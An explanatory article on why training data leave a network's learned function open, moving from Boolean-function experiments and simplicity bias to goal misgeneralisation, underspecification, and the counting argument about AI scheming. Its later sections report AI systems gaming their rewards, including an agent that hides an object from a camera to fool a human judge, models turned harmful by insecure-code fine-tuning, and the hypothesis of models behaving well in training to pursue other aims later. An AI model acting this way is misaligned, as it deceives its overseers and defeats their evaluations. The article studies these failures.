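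The penalty also failed when the loss favoured the wrong function more strongly, and no strength that Peters and colleagues tried brought the transformers close to the intended function. This next target was the majority of four bits out of 30, with ties counted as 1, and the flip rate was 32 per cent. The best classifier for noisy inputs is then OR, which outputs 1 unless all four received bits are 0. OR is about 2 percentage points more accurate on those inputs than the majority function.

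These flip rates are high. For the random functions, the intended function usually remained the best classifier at rates below about 10 per cent, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that natural datasets may not be noisy enough to produce the effect. They also studied only independent flips on uniform inputs. The XOR example with p = 0.1 suggests that less noise can be enough when the inputs are biased. In that example, XOR and the constant 0 are equally accurate at a flip rate of exactly 10 per cent. Above that rate the constant is better, because a received 1 is then more likely to be a flipped 0 than a true 1. If only 1 per cent of the bits were 1s, a flip rate just above 1 per cent would be enough.

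## If so many functions fit, why do networks often learn the intended one?

After a network has seen m of the 2ⁿ possible inputs to a Boolean function, 2 to the power (2ⁿ − m) functions still fit every example. A ten-bit function has 1,024 possible inputs. After the network has seen 500 of them, 2⁵²⁴ functions still fit, a number with 158 digits. On any single unseen input, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1. Only about two in a million agree with the intended function on at least 60 per cent of the unseen inputs.

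If training picked one of the fitting functions at random, a trained network would do no better than chance on new inputs, but trained networks often do far better. In one of Paren's experiments, the inputs had 16 bits and the correct output was the parity of eight of them. A feedforward network and a transformer both learned this function perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, although at least 2 to the power 57,536 functions fitted those examples.

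### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms perform equally well on unseen inputs if we average over all possible target functions. For Boolean functions, the average error on unseen inputs is exactly ½. *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* (Franco, 2001) gives a short proof. For any unseen input, we can pair each target function with the one that differs from it only on that input. Both targets produce the same training examples, so the learner gives the same answer on that input, which is right for one target and wrong for the other.

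Franco also trained a network with seven hidden units on each of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits. Half of the rows served for training, a quarter for deciding when to stop and a quarter for testing. The average accuracy on the test rows was 50 per cent, as the proof requires, but it varied greatly with the function's sensitivity:

| Average sensitivity | Number of functions | Accuracy on unseen rows |
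|---|---|---|
| 0 (constants) | 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 96 | 88% |
| 1 | 424 | 83% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 8,416 | 65% |
| 1.75 | 13,568 | 55% |
| 2 to 2.25 | 34,092 | 46% |
| 2.5 to 2.75 | 8,416 | 41% |
| 3 | 424 | 40% |
| 3.25 to 3.5 | 96 | 35% |
| 4 (parity and its negation) | 2 | 50% |

The last row covers only two functions, so its higher figure means little. Because the overall average is fixed, the network's good results on low-sensitivity functions had to be offset by below-chance results on others. Thornton's networks fit this pattern, doing worse than chance on the missing row of 4-bit parity.

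The theorem's uniform average assumes that every target function is equally likely. This is like filling in each unseen row by tossing a coin, so the seen rows contain no information about the others. Almost all the functions in this average have no pattern. Writing out the table for a function of ten bits takes 1,024 bits, and fewer than one such function in 16 million has a description shorter than 1,000 bits, because there are too few short descriptions. Designers rarely want a patternless function, so networks can still succeed on the tasks people give them, but the theorem implies that they can do so only if their inductive bias suits those tasks. For the same reason, the number of fitting functions does not give the probability that training will find a bad one, which matters for counting arguments about AI alignment.

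### What do networks with random weights compute?

Training adjusts a network's weights, and many weight settings can produce the same function. Some functions have far more of these settings than others. In Bland's small network, XOR took up 0.076 per cent of the weight space, compared with the 6.25 per cent it would have had if the 16 two-bit functions had equal shares. Franco suggested in 2001 that enlarging a network adds many more weight settings for simple functions than for complex ones.

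Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested a similar idea in 2018. They drew the weights of small networks at random, without any training, and recorded which Boolean function each network computed. According to Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the probability P(f) of a function f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K(f):

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

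where a and b are constants. Ideally, K(f) would be the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes f. No algorithm can calculate that length for every function, so the experimenters estimated it from how well the truth table compresses, with a measure related to the method behind ZIP files. For ReLU networks, the result hardly depended on how they drew the weights.

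These experiments could not show that the bias makes trained networks generalise, because nobody could change the bias and observe the effect. Mingard and colleagues found a way to weaken it using tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1. When a tanh network's random weights are widely spread, small changes in the input can grow from layer to layer, and the network computes complex functions more often.

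The networks had ten layers and took seven-bit inputs. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights to estimate the bias, then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. Networks with a narrow spread of starting weights generalised well when the target was simple. Networks with a spread eight times as wide also fitted all the training examples but did significantly worse on the simple targets. Both kinds did poorly on very complex targets.

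The wide-spread networks had a weaker bias, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that they were still about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. However, the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so complex functions can be more likely as a group even though each one is less likely. In the narrow-spread networks, as complexity increased, each function's probability fell at about the same rate as the number of functions rose, so random weights were about equally likely to give a function at any level of complexity.

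Changing the spread of the starting weights could also affect how gradient descent proceeds, so a difference after training doesn't by itself prove that the random-weight bias is responsible. A second result makes that explanation more convincing. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is about one in 850 for 64 examples and an error of 10 per cent. Mingard and colleagues multiplied probabilities of this kind by the probabilities measured with random weights. The product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for both spreads and for several targets. They conclude that gradient descent plays a secondary role here, but leave open that it adds useful biases of its own.

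The evidence from larger tasks is less direct. On two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), networks with a wider spread of starting weights again generalised worse, but these tasks are too large for the experimenters to calculate the same predictions.

### How many examples does such a bias save?

A standard bound shows what the random-weight probabilities are worth. Suppose random weights compute the intended function with probability p. A network drawn at random from all those that fit m random examples then typically has an error of at most roughly

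ln(1/p)/m

on fresh inputs from the same distribution. If p is one in a billion and m is 500, the bound is about 4 per cent. If all ten-bit functions were equally likely, p would be 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ and ln(1/p) about 710. The bound for 500 examples would then exceed 1, which guarantees nothing.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) describes a related theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues, which shows that if a narrow network produced the labels, a much larger network drawn at random from those that fit those labels will generalise well, even without gradient descent. Harel and colleagues extended the analysis to networks with binary weights that also fit wrong labels. These networks still generalise, but less accurately. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the error on equally noisy test labels approaches 2ε(1 − ε). With 10 per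 cent wrong labels, this is 18 per cent, or 10 per cent when measured against the correct labels.

All these guarantees concern inputs from the training distribution, and none applies to a region that training never samples.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers measure a function's simplicity in several ways, and the results can conflict. The table compares four measures for functions of 11 bits.

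| Function | Description length | Circuit size | Degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | short | no gates | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | short | small | 11 | 2.7 |
| Parity | short | 10 XOR gates | 11 | 11 |
| Typical random function | about 2,048 bits | over 100 gates | 11 | about 5.5 |

Parity is simple by the first two measures and as complex as possible by the other two. Majority also has the highest possible degree, but most of its weight is on products of few bits. For functions with outputs ±1, the average sensitivity is the average number of bits per product, with each product counted in proportion to its squared weight. For the majority of three bits, this is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5.

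Paren's 16-bit parity shows why the choice of simplicity measure matters. Its sensitivity and degree are both 8, and 8 is also the average sensitivity of random 16-bit functions. Polynomials of degree 6 or less have 14,893 adjustable weights, almost certainly enough to fit 8,000 examples exactly. Neither low sensitivity nor low degree can therefore explain why both networks found the parity. The parity has a short description, since 16 bits are enough to state which inputs count. Paren attributes the success to simplicity bias. If that is right, the relevant simplicity here must be closer to description length or circuit size.

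Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a preference for short descriptions from small weights. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and have unlimited working memory. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let N be the smallest sum of squared weights, in units of δ², with which such a network can compute a function f. As K(f) grows, the ratio of N to

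K(f)/log₂K(f)

approaches 1. In the cheapest networks, most nonzero weights are as small as possible, so N is roughly the number of nonzero weights. Recording the position of each takes about log₂N bits, so together they can store a program of about N log₂N bits. Setting this equal to K(f) gives the formula.

Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, would therefore favour short programs if training found the best possible weights, but Musat's theorem does not show that gradient descent finds them. Musat also thinks ordinary random weights are unlikely to give each function the probability that its program length implies. This does not contradict the measurements by Mingard and colleagues, who used small feedforward networks and measured complexity with a compressor instead of program length.

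A third theorem, from *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026), uses degree. The paper constructs a transformer for any function that is a sum of ω products of D bits each, with some restrictions on the weights and the number of products. The sharpness of this transformer, meaning how strongly small random changes to its weights raise the loss, grows at most in proportion to ωD³. Flat solutions with small weights generalise well, so functions with few, short products get better guarantees. The argument assumes that training finds a solution at least as flat as the constructed one, with weights at least as small. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers met this condition by a factor of about 100.

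### Transformers and low sensitivity

The best-studied bias in transformers is towards low sensitivity. Peters and colleagues point out that low-sensitivity functions tolerate noise. If each bit flips with probability r, a function with average sensitivity s changes its output on at most a fraction rs of inputs. Many intended functions probably have low sensitivity, since changing one small detail of the input seldom changes the right answer.

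Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked for the origin of this bias in the weight space. They generated transformers of two to six layers with random weights, 500 for each of four sampling methods, and tested them on 100-bit inputs. For the vast majority of these inputs, few of the 100 possible single-bit flips changed the output, and often none did.

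They also proved that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has some inputs at every sufficiently large length for which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, because every flip changes its output. Copying the first bit has none either, because flipping that bit always changes the output, even though the function's average sensitivity is only 1. The weight settings that compute either function reliably at every length therefore have zero volume. This argument doesn't apply to majority, because a single flip makes no difference when one side has a clear lead.

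Random Boolean functions often have an insensitive input, one whose output stays the same when any single bit is flipped, but random transformers are biased towards having them. Kövér and colleagues calculated that any given input to a random function of N bits is insensitive with probability 2⁻ᴺ. There are 2ᴺ inputs, so on average one of them is insensitive, and the chance that at least one exists is about 63 per cent. For random transformers, that chance is 100 per cent when the inputs are long enough.

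The paper calls functions without insensitive inputs "provably unlearnable", which is misleading for inputs of ordinary length. In its own experiments, trained transformers perfectly learned to copy the first bit of 100-bit inputs. They also learned majority perfectly, but not parity. The theorem does not rule this out at that length. For a transformer of width 512 with six layers, it guarantees at least N^37.6 insensitive inputs, where N is the input length in bits. At N = 100, this is far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs that exist, so the guarantee can only hold for inputs of more than about 310 bits. The theorem also concerns random weights, and extending it to trained ones relies on evidence that training resembles a random choice among the weights that fit the data.

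### Parity of a hidden subset

A network can also fail in the opposite situation, where the examples are enough to identify the intended function but training does not find it. This can happen when a designer knows that the correct output is a parity but not which bits count. If hᵢ is 1 when bit i counts and 0 when it does not, three examples might give these equations modulo 2:

| Input | Output | Equation |
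|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | h₁ + h₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | h₂ + h₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives h₃ = 1 (modulo 2, −1 equals 1). Then h₂ = 0 and h₁ = 1, so the output is the parity of the first and third bits. In general, n examples determine the subset if their inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input is a sum of others modulo 2. For 100 bits, 110 random examples have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of containing such a set, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about a million elementary steps.

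The examples determine the answer only because the designer knows that it is a parity, since 32 of the 256 Boolean functions of three bits fit the three rows above. Ordinary gradient training works without this knowledge and can need far more data and computation. Paren trained a transformer on a parity of 11 bits out of 22, using 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps, and the transformer reached 70 per cent accuracy on fresh examples. Gaussian elimination would have needed about 30 examples, and a computer could have tried all 705,432 possible subsets. A feedforward network learned parities of this size reliably from 80,000 examples, so the difficulty also depends on the architecture.

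The cause lies in how little the gradient reveals about the subset. Write the output as ±1, let g(x) be the network's output and w one of its weights. The gradient of the mean squared error is the average of

2(g(x) − χ_S(x)) · ∂g/∂w,

where χ_S(x) is the parity of the correct subset S. Only the part with χ_S depends on S, and its average is −2 times the weight of the product χ_S in the Fourier–Walsh expansion of ∂g/∂w. There are 2ⁿ such products, one for each subset, and the squares of their weights add up to the average square of ∂g/∂w. If this average is at most 1, a typical weight in the expansion is no larger than 2 to the power −n/2.

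When the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset typically has a size of about 10⁻¹⁵, so nearly every subset gives almost the same gradient. Estimating the gradient from a random batch of B examples adds an error of about 1/√B, so detecting the difference would take a batch of around 10³⁰ examples. If the subset contains only five bits, there are about 75 million candidates and the typical size is about 1/8,700, which is large enough to detect. This is why networks can learn parities of a few bits.

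### What the hardness claims assume

This argument covers most subsets but not all, because a designer who knew the subset could start the network with weights that already compute its parity. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem on fixed parities covers part of what the argument leaves out. The argument also requires uniform rather than strongly biased inputs.

The limit also depends on training using only averages over many examples, with some noise or rounding, and on the network and the number of steps not being exponentially large. Without noise, the limit disappears in theory. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* also proves that a specially designed network, trained on one example at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Its architecture and starting weights have to be built for that purpose, so we can infer little about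 ordinary training from this result.

None of this relies on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP. If some labels are wrong at random, however, each wrong one produces a false equation, and Gaussian elimination then usually gives a wrong subset. Researchers know of no efficient method for this noisy version and generally believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Different training data, with correct labels, can remove the obstacle. Suppose the transformer also learns to write down the running parity after each bit. Each step is at most an XOR of two bits, which has degree 2. Lintilhac and Shaikh's bound on the error for parity grows linearly with the number of bits if the transformer works in steps, but exponentially if it answers at once. The intermediate outputs also reveal which bits count when the subset is hidden, because the running parity changes only when a relevant bit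 is 1.

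## Where has the gap been observed in larger trained systems?

Lecturers and textbooks often illustrate the gap with a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies every photograph correctly, including some kept out of training, but fails on a new batch. Eventually someone notices that the network has learned to recognise the weather, because the original photographs with tanks all show cloudy days and the others all show sunny days.

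The tank story probably never happened. In the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected versions going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or differences in film development. Gwern traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one appears to have confirmed this.

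Gwern accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but thinks the story exaggerates it, because image classifiers usually keep much of their accuracy on new datasets. In one comparison, a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent on a different dataset.

Better-documented cases come from medicine. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to report cancer if the photograph contained a ruler, and a pneumonia detector that predicted the disease more often for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Another popular example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, is real, but its makers deliberately trained it to do this.

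### CoinRun

Video games let experimenters control exactly which features occur together during training. In reinforcement learning, a network called the agent chooses actions, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

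Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further. As with the rare row of XOR, a few examples were enough to favour the intended function. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find coins throughout the level. Since no training level had a coin in the other four fifths, inductive bias must have helped it there. Varying the object's position worked less well in a maze game, where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at varying positions within a region around that corner, the agent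 kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent can touch the coin by accident on its way to the end of a level, so it is hard to tell how completely it ignored the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, perhaps often by accident. Shah and colleagues' agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it may have had a weak tendency to seek the coin.

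"Go to the end" is also only one description of what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got that far, so it had learned to move right. The system's critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, had instead learned to associate reward with the wall. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

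In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward was the same for either goal.

### Goal misgeneralisation in other systems

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The system remains competent in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. In Shah and colleagues' definition, "goal" describes only behaviour, so the network need not represent the goal internally or want anything.

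One example is a grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one for each collision with a monster. Shields protect the agent and destroy monsters on contact, but earn no points. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after most monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples as a result. Even the short episodes gave some evidence of the intended goal, because apples earned points and shields did not. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended.

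In Shah and colleagues' next example, which they did not design to fail, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed from one episode to the next, and during training a partner often showed it to the agent. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have detected the problem, because its inputs included its past rewards.

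The third example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, where the model had to ask for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The samples fitted both "ask about every unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also contained an instruction to give the answer once all values were known, which should have ruled out the second rule.

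Later models also tend to settle on one reading of an ambiguous request. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave coding models underspecified versions of standard programming tasks and collected ten programs for each. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The ambiguity here was in the request, not the training data. A user who repeated the request and compared the answers would often have seen no sign that the request was ambiguous.

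These examples show that goal misgeneralisation occurs, but not how often. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. Whether we should expect training in general to produce such failures is a separate question.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Researchers can look for ambiguity in the training data without guessing which features the network has confused. They train several copies of the network with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights or the order of the examples, and compare their outputs on unusual inputs.

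For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

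The same paper examined ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification and distinguish it from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. Such a conflict can arise when surgeons mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, because the marks may reflect information that is not visible in the photograph. The most accurate classifier on these photographs has to use the ink, so every well-trained copy should share that defect. If copies with equal test scores instead behave differently, the training data cannot have determined their behavior.

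However, copies can agree even when the data leave the answer open. The CoinRun agents moved right whichever seed Langosco and colleagues used, and all five of Ma and colleagues' transformers computed OR, although XOR fitted their training data equally well. In both cases, a shared inductive bias led every copy to the same solution. Comparing seeds therefore reveals an ambiguity only when random differences in training can lead to different solutions, and D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative.

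More recent measurements show the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) a speech model six times on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. Across the six runs, the share of words the model got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers. The run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. In a separate set of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers, for whom the model was least accurate, varied by 4.68 points.

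All six runs started from identical weights, so the starting point can't explain the difference. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, still left 78 per cent of the variation in the main fairness measure. The order of the training examples is the most likely cause of the rest, although the researchers did not control every source of randomness in the hardware.

Ginjala and colleagues also examined how the training data affect the variation between seeds. They compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio. With 460 hours of clear speech, the seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons. Adding 500 hours of more varied speech reduced this to six. But increasing the amount of clear speech from 100 to 460 hours had raised the variation between seeds by 37 per cent, and repeating the same recordings raised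 it by 20 per cent on the main measure. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, though a direct test of the two was inconclusive.

Variation between seeds also makes it harder to tell which of two models is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) reports a simulation for medical imaging that assumed a standard deviation of one percentage point between seeds. Under that assumption, a one-point lead was very likely to be misleading, however large the test set. The assumption was based on datasets of only a few hundred cases, so it may be too pessimistic for larger ones.

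### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, so one can predict where a planet will be by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which can also predict a planet's position and applies to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

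Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance, but the results were poor. They searched for a formula to describe its outputs on each of five samples of solar systems and found a different one each time. Three of the formulas did not include distance, and one made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

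The comparison is somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the orbit, so a network that receives only positions has little information about the mass. But this doesn't explain why distance was missing from the formulas.

The network had also done what it was trained to do, so these results show a gap only if the designer expected a network that predicts orbits well to have learned physics it could use elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. A network trained to predict moves, then fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves had not required it to tell the two boards apart.

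Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that a transformer's architecture can favour one method over the other. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. The new study used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. It then varied how many past positions the transformer received:

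| Past positions available | How well internal activity encodes the force (R²) | How well it encodes the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Predicting the next position with Newton's laws requires only the last two positions, while fitting an ellipse works better with many. The figures show what researchers could read out of the network's activity, but they don't prove that the network used it. The transformer with 100 positions made the more accurate predictions, so a designer who wanted a network that used Newton's laws would have picked the wrong one by comparing prediction errors.

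### Unexpected changes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

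The fine-tuning examples contain only code, so they fit at least two functions. One writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, and the other behaves badly towards users in general.

Two control experiments help to explain why models fine-tuned on insecure code behaved badly elsewhere. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code with an educational framing, so insecure code alone is not enough. Supplying insecure code for teaching is helpful, so training on those examples need not lead to bad behaviour in other settings. The models may have generalised from the apparent intention behind the examples, although the controls don't prove this.

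In the Boolean experiments, networks started from random weights and had no established answer for the missing rows. Betley and colleagues' models, by contrast, already gave acceptable answers to general questions. Fine-tuning changed answers to those questions even though the fine-tuning data did not include them.

### Ambiguous samples and wrong objectives

In CoinRun the reward was correct, and only the range of training levels was too narrow. In other cases the reward itself measures the wrong thing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which it raised by flipping the block over. In a boat-racing game, an agent received points for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same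 blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Another agent was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged its success through a camera. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

One way to distinguish the two problems is to apply the training reward to the behaviour that the designer dislikes:

| System | Score by the training reward | What would help |
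|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent in a level with the coin elsewhere | low if it misses the coin | more varied levels |
| Agent following a misleading partner | negative | more varied partners |
| Boat going in circles | high | a different reward |
| Robot turning the block over | high | a different reward |

In the XOR example, the CoinRun agent's problem is like leaving out the row (1, 1), and the boat's problem is like including that row with the wrong label. Krakovna and colleagues note that when the reward is flawed, a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

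The meaning of "specification" varies between publications. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that goal misgeneralisation can happen even with a correct specification. But an earlier article by Krakovna and colleagues counts the choice of training environment as part of the specification, which would make the fixed coin in CoinRun a specification error too.

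Sometimes the evidence does not show which problem occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended rule did. However, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model learned what the feedback rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such requests were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

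### How far does the Boolean picture carry over?

CoinRun can be written as a small Boolean problem. Let x₁ be +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and define x₂ the same way for the end of the level. The intended function is x₁, but the two bits are always equal in training, so x₂ fits the data equally well. Only levels where the bits differ can distinguish the two functions.

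This explains why the training levels didn't determine which function the agent learned, but not why the agent went to the right. Both functions have degree 1, and the min-degree interpolator is their average, ½(x₁ + x₂), which is zero whenever the bits differ. The agent usually followed x₂ instead. A real agent receives pixels, and one feature may be easier to detect or learn from than another. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer features that are simpler or that their architecture favours, but the Boolean version leaves out these differences.

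The tree game studied by Shah and colleagues also differs from a truth table in that the agent's actions change its inputs, so no fixed set of training probabilities describes the process. The agent earned points for cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, there were always plenty of trees, so cutting as fast as possible worked as well as cutting sustainably. As it improved, it destroyed nearly the whole forest and earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to cut sustainably.

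For language models, it is also unclear which inputs count as unseen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so almost no long prompt appears word for word in the training data. Most new prompts cause no trouble, because they resemble the training text in relevant ways. A familiar input can also produce an error. Gopher's original training data very probably included simple sums, and the expression 6 + 2 was unusual only in comparison with the ten samples in the prompt.

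Agreement between language models trained with different random seeds seems to change gradually with token frequency, rather than at a boundary. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models assign to the next token. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones, and on function words such as "the" than on content words. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smaller models' predictions never did.

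## Does the gap make misaligned AI the expected result of training?

Some writers on AI safety think that it does. They argue that because training data leave so much open, a powerful AI will probably turn out misaligned, which means that it will pursue something other than what its designers intended. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Very many functions or goals fit the training data.
2. Only a few of them are what the designers intended.
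3. Training does not favour the intended few over the rest.

If all three premises are true, training will probably produce an unintended function or goal. This is a counting argument. The first two premises hold for any Boolean function with several missing rows, and most of the dispute is about the third.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out a strict version of the counting argument for scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A model that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve it. The argument concludes that "more" schemers than non-schemers do well in training. Carlsmith explained this version without endorsing it.

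### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning would prove that networks always overfit, fitting their training examples but failing on new ones. They cite networks that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, yet the trained networks generalised.

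Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers rewarded networks for errors on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent, even though many of the bad solutions were nearby in weight space.

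Partly for this reason, Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The parody refutes the third premise if that premise means that training picks among functions at random. It is weaker evidence that training favours the intended function on all inputs, because new addition problems are much like the training examples, whereas the worry about AI is mainly about situations that training never sampled.

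Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning must be biased towards what people want, since it would otherwise have no economic value. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* offered a different explanation: engineers have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise, and when one generalises badly, they change the dataset and train again. If so, the systems that reach the market behave well partly because engineers kept correcting them.

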